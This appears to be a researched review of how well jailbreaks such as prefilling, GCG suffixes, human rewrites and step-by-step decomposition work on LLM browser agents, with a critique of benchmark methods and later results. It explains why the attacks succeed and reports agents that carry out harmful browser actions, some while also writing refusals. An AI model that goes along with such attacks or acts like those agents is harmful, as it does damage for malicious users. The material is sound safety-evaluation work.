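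Gupta and colleagues measured a refusal signal, a pattern of activations associated with refusal, in five models. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the models, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of the prevented cases, the model stopped using the tool rather than making a safe call. The weaker signal is therefore part of the cause, but in most of the models it explains only a minority of the failures.

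### Why the attacks themselves work in both settings

Of the explanations for particular attacks, the one for prefilling has the best support. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They studied two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, as chatbots, and compared the versions trained to refuse with the base models, which lacked that training.

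The researchers first showed that the opening words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama base model produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that a helpful answer seldom follows a refusal. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe just by making that opening more likely.

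To see whether the trained models relied on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the next-token predictions of the trained and base models at each position *k*. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

*D*(π_trained(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*))

Here *x* is the request and *y*_<*k* is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Consistent with this, prefilling more tokens of a harmful answer raised the ASR of the trained models from near zero to over 50%.

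Qi and colleagues explain how training could produce this weakness. People who write example refusals have no reason to begin one with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalize the harmful text that would follow one. This makes Kumar's guess about reward hacking more plausible, because it shows how training could reward the opening words and little else.

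The same explanation covers the GCG and random-search suffixes, since both searches optimize for a compliant opening. It also fits the high scores of the prefilled Claude agents. An agent's usual format might have a weaker version of the same effect, since the logged agents introduce their actions with a stock phrase about accomplishing the goal, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this. A weak opening also cannot fully explain the results, because the Claude 3 Opus agent still did not attempt many tasks with prefilling alone.

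If the account is right, training that reaches further into the reply should make prefilling less effective. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, and it became more resistant to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result with another training method, which suppressed unsafe text well beyond the opening and improved resistance to prefilling. The information needed for a late refusal seems to be available. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of harm grew clearer as a harmful reply got longer, although to read these signs the researchers had to insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of a reply.

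There is also some evidence that jailbreaking a model is easier when it has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then ran a GCG search in each setting. The search overcame refusals more often and in fewer rounds when the model had tools. Unlike BrowserART, this compares one attack method in both settings. But the team searched for new suffixes in each setting, so the result shows that refusals were more fragile with tools but doesn't show that a suffix made for a chatbot will work on an agent.

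Jailbreak-style pressure in the wording had less consistent effects. When Gupta and colleagues added it to their tool requests, the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal rose in two of the five models, stayed the same in two and fell slightly in one.

The human rewrites, which worked best on BrowserART, are the hardest to explain by how the reply opens, because they change the request and usually don't dictate the reply's first words. They may work on both chatbots and agents because the same backbone model reads the request, and a disguise that hides the harm from a chatbot also hides it from an agent. Or the agent may already have been close to complying and needed only a small push. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take requests that a model refuses both as a chatbot and as an agent, and try the same rewrites in each setting.

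## Limits of the setup and comparison with other benchmarks

Measuring how well a jailbreak transfers from chatbots to browser agents requires four scores for each model: its ASR as a chatbot without the attack (*C₀*) and with it (*C₁*), and its ASR as an agent without the attack (*A₀*) and with it (*A₁*). Kumar and colleagues report *C₀*, *A₀* and *A₁*, but not *C₁*, because they did not run the four attacks on the chatbots.

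Without *C₁*, nobody can compare an attack's conversion rate in chat with its rate in the browser. The GCG suffix, for example, converted 58% of the tasks that the GPT-4o agent had refused. The published scores are consistent with the same suffix converting 80% of the chatbot's 88 refusals, which would make it less effective in the browser than in chat, or only 20%, which would make it more effective.

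Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that the jailbreaks "transfer effectively" to agents, but soften this to "transfer decently" in their conclusion. They compare agent and chatbot scores for only one attack, prefilling, and describe the agents' results as similar to the chatbot results of Andriushchenko and colleagues. But the chatbot tests used different requests and a template, and the agents' scores included the human rewrites.

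### Retries and unequal numbers of tries

Because Kumar's team retried only refused tasks and never repeated the direct ask, chance alone could raise an attack's score. If each refused task has a chance *q* of succeeding on a second run with no attack, the expected score after that run is:

*A₀* + (100 − *A₀*) × *q*

Claude 3 Opus refused 89 tasks. If each had a 3% chance (*q*) of succeeding on a rerun, rerunning them would add about 2.7 points, roughly as much as the GCG suffix did. For GPT-4o, *q* would have to be 58% to account for the suffix's 15 extra tasks, which is hard to believe at temperature 0. Chance could therefore explain many of the small gains but not the large ones.

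The human rewrites also had three versions, while the other attacks had one, and Kumar and colleagues don't say how they combined the three into one score. If success with any version counted, and each version had the same independent chance *p* of success, three tries would overturn a share 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of the refusals. The 92% on GPT-4o would then imply a *p* of 57%, below the 77% that the prefix prompt achieved in a single try. By the same calculation, the prefix prompt would also beat a single human rewrite on GPT-4-turbo (85% against 69%) and Gemini (31% against 22%).

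On the other five agents, the rewrites would still lead. The calculation probably underestimates them, because versions of the same request are likely to succeed on the same tasks, in which case each version must have had a success rate above *p*. Still, the rewrites' large lead is partly due to having more tries. Extra tries also raise the ensemble score, which Kumar and colleagues describe as allowing five tries per task, though with three rewrites it could be as many as seven.

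### Judge errors and sampling error

Kumar and colleagues give no error rate for GPT-4o's verdicts as judge. Even a small error rate would distort the low scores. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of refusals, an agent that refused everything would score 5, almost half of Claude 3 Opus's score under the direct ask. The same error rate would add only about one point to the GPT-4o agent's 74.

Other teams checked their judges' accuracy. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), another test of harmful requests to browser agents, also used GPT-4o as the judge. On tasks where two human annotators agreed, the team compared GPT-4o's verdicts with the humans' using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.82. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) ran BrowserART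 and two other benchmarks with different judge models. After a first round of corrections, the team spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and found discrepancies in 7%.

GPT-4o also judged its own runs. If it wrote something harmful because it failed to recognize the harm, it might miss the harm again as the judge, making its score too low. It could also be unusually strict with its own output. A second judge model would have helped detect either bias.

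The number of tasks limits precision too. If the 100 behaviors stand for a larger pool of similar requests, the 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* is roughly:

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100)

The margin of error is about 10 points for a score near 50% and 6 points for a score of 11%. The direct-ask scores of Llama 3.1 (10), Claude 3 Opus (11) and o1-preview (13) are therefore too close to rank. GPT-4o's rise from 12 as a chatbot to 74 as an agent is much larger than this margin.

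The margins are wider for the share of refusals overturned, because it is calculated from fewer tasks. The GCG suffix overturned 58% of GPT-4o's refusals, but that figure is based on 26 tasks and has a margin of about 19 points. Some of the 100 tasks are also closely related, including five that use CAPTCHA pages and five that use WhatsApp chats. An agent that attempts one CAPTCHA will probably attempt the others, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives.

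### One framework and simple websites

Kumar's team dropped SeeAct, leaving OpenHands, which presented web pages as text, as the only agent framework. The results cannot show how much of the agents' compliance comes from OpenHands, or whether agents that work from screenshots would behave the same way.

The imitation websites are another simplification. Chiang and colleagues also ran their complete GPT-4o agent on real websites. The table gives the results as the number of runs out of 30 for each type of website.

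| Outcome | Imitation websites | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Clear denial | 16 (53.3%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Soft denial (refuses but also acts) | 0 (0%) | 7 (23.3%) |
| No denial | 14 (46.7%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| Harmful plan (part of "no denial") | 10 (33.3%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Completed harmful action (part of "harmful plan") | 10 (33.3%) | 1 (3.3%) |

Clear denials fell by 43.3 percentage points on the real sites, but completed harmful actions also fell, by 30 points. Chiang and colleagues had expected more refusals on real sites, because language models are more willing to help with harmful requests framed as fiction, and an agent that recognized a fake website might take the request less seriously. The researchers suggest that the complexity of real pages made it harder for the agent to assess the harm and to finish the task.

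If this holds more widely, BrowserART's simple websites understated the agents' willingness to misbehave on real sites and overstated their ability to do so. The sample is small, but one odd request can't explain the drop of 13 clear denials, which must involve at least five of the ten requests. The fall in completed actions may reflect GPT-4o's skill at the time more than the effect of real websites, and a more capable agent might complete actions that this one started but didn't finish.

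### SafeArena and AgentHarm

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that benchmarks for attacks on agents lack universally comparable metrics beyond the attack success rate (ASR). Even the ASR is hard to compare, because some researchers count attempts and others count completed tasks.

SafeArena has 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a similar harmless one, on four working websites: a forum, a shop, a code repository and a store management system. Tur and colleagues sort each run into one of four levels:

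- the agent refuses immediately;
- it starts the task but refuses later;
- it tries to complete the task and fails;
- it completes the task.

By the judge's count, GPT-4o attempted or completed 68.7% of the harmful tasks (the last two levels) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.0%. BrowserART's scores for direct requests are 74% for GPT-4o and 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o was much more compliant on both benchmarks, although the Claude versions may differ, since Tur and colleagues cite Anthropic's October 2024 release and Kumar's team used the one from June.

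The two benchmarks also distinguish refusals from attempts differently. Human raters classed 45.1% of Claude's runs as late refusals, in which the agent began the task before refusing. Tur and colleagues count these as refusals, but Kumar's judge could count such a run as an attempt if the early steps were harmful enough. Counting all the late refusals as attempts would raise Claude's combined share of attempts and completions in the human ratings from 36.1% to 81.2%.

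GPT-4o's SafeArena score falls from 68.7% to 34.7% when only completed tasks are counted instead of all attempts. Elsewhere, the paper gives a completion rate of 22.8%, apparently from a program that checks the website's final state. The two completion rates may also cover different sets of tasks. Tur and colleagues give the total as 250 tasks, but neither 68.7% nor 34.7% corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 250. Both percentages do fit the 150 harmful tasks that people wrote without a language model's help.

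The harmless twins allow a better check on ability than BrowserART's 10 harmless tasks. If R(*Sᵢ*) is 1 when the agent completes safe task *i* and 0 otherwise, and R(*Hᵢ*) is the same for its harmful twin, the normalized safety score is:

1 − Σ R(*Sᵢ*) R(*Hᵢ*) / Σ R(*Sᵢ*)

The score is based on the safe tasks an agent could do, and gives the share for which it did not complete the harmful version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0% and GPT-4o 31.7%. Llama 3.2 scored 34.0%, slightly better than GPT-4o, although it refused only 11.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.4% for GPT-4o. The two tasks in a pair are seldom equally difficult, so the score does not fully separate refusal from failure.

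Tur and colleagues also tried a jailbreak in which a person gives the agent a harmful task as a series of innocent-looking steps. It worked on all 49 tasks they tried it on, each of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had previously refused. They allowed up to three tries per task and needed 1.26 on average. This supports BrowserART's finding that human attackers are effective, but the test has the same retry bias and doesn't include a comparison with a chatbot.

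AgentHarm, which Rodríguez and colleagues used for their component tests, has no websites. Tur and colleagues describe it as a test of whether agents can complete harmful tasks in text by calling synthetic tools. AgentHarm requires an agent to be both willing and able to finish the task, whereas BrowserART counts even a clumsy attempt. Hagag and colleagues add that AgentHarm's metrics separate refusals at the planning stage from failures during execution. The same model could therefore score very differently on AgentHarm and BrowserART, even if it behaved the same way on both.

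In all three benchmarks, the user wants to do harm. But an agent can also do damage during a harmless task, for example by submitting sensitive information. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk by having people rate individual actions on real websites.

### Results on later models

Hagag and colleagues ran the 100 BrowserART tasks on newer models in 2026. They separately counted the tasks an agent completed and those in which it took harmful actions but didn't finish. Adding the two gives the closest match to BrowserART's count of attempts. All figures are percentages under the direct ask.

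| Backbone model | Harmful action, task unfinished | Task completed | Total | Total with a planner and two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 9 | 17 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 10 | 24 | 58 |
| Llama 70B | 16 | 27 | 43 | 56 |

GPT-5.4 attempted far fewer tasks than GPT-4o, and inability doesn't explain the difference, because every agent completed more than 92% of 42 harmless tasks. But GPT-4o's total is 24%, compared with 74% in the original study. Hagag's team used a different agent program and Llama 3.3 as the judge. They also put the request in the user's message, while OpenHands puts it in the system prompt. In Chiang's tests, GPT-4o refused every request that was not in the system prompt, so the request's position may partly explain the lower total, but no one has isolated the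 cause. Progress is therefore fairly measured from 24% to 3%, within the same setup, rather than from 74%.

The last column shows another effect of agent design. A planner model receives the harmful request and gives short instructions to two specialists, one for clicking and filling in fields and one for scrolling and navigation, which never receive the original request. This arrangement more than doubled GPT-4o's total and quadrupled Qwen's. It had little effect on GPT-5.4, but that model's total rose to 28% in a different arrangement, where a planner gave a detailed list of actions to a single executor. GPT-5.4 completed only three of those tasks, so counting only completed tasks would miss most of the increase.

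A low score in the browser does not guarantee a low score elsewhere. On OS-Harm, a test of harmful tasks on a desktop computer, the single GPT-5.4 agent took harmful actions or completed the task in 20.5% of 44 cases. Acting and apologizing in the same run also continued after the 2024 models. According to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), GPT-5.1 often carried out harmful browser actions and then wrote a refusal.

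Hagag's team added no jailbreaks, so their results update only BrowserART's direct-ask scores. There is more evidence on prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, wrote injections by hand from descriptions of published attacks, and none of 140 multi-step attempts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Saban also cites Anthropic's system card (testing report) for Sonnet 4.6, which gives an injection success rate of 1.29%, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. The attacker in these tests is a website, not the user, so the scores are not comparable with BrowserART's. None of these later studies tested BrowserART's four attacks, so it remains open how well those attacks would work on agents from 2025 or 2026.

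Some of the original experiments can no longer be repeated. Saban notes that Anthropic has withdrawn all the Claude 3 models from its programming interface, including the two that Kumar's team tested. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, an April 2026 release note from the software company Agno, lists Claude 4.6 and later models as not supporting prefilling. In June 2026 a developer posted *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* on a Google forum, with an error message requiring the conversation to end with a user message. That rule blocks prefilling, the attack that worked best on the Claude agents, but people who run open models on their own machines can still prefill replies.
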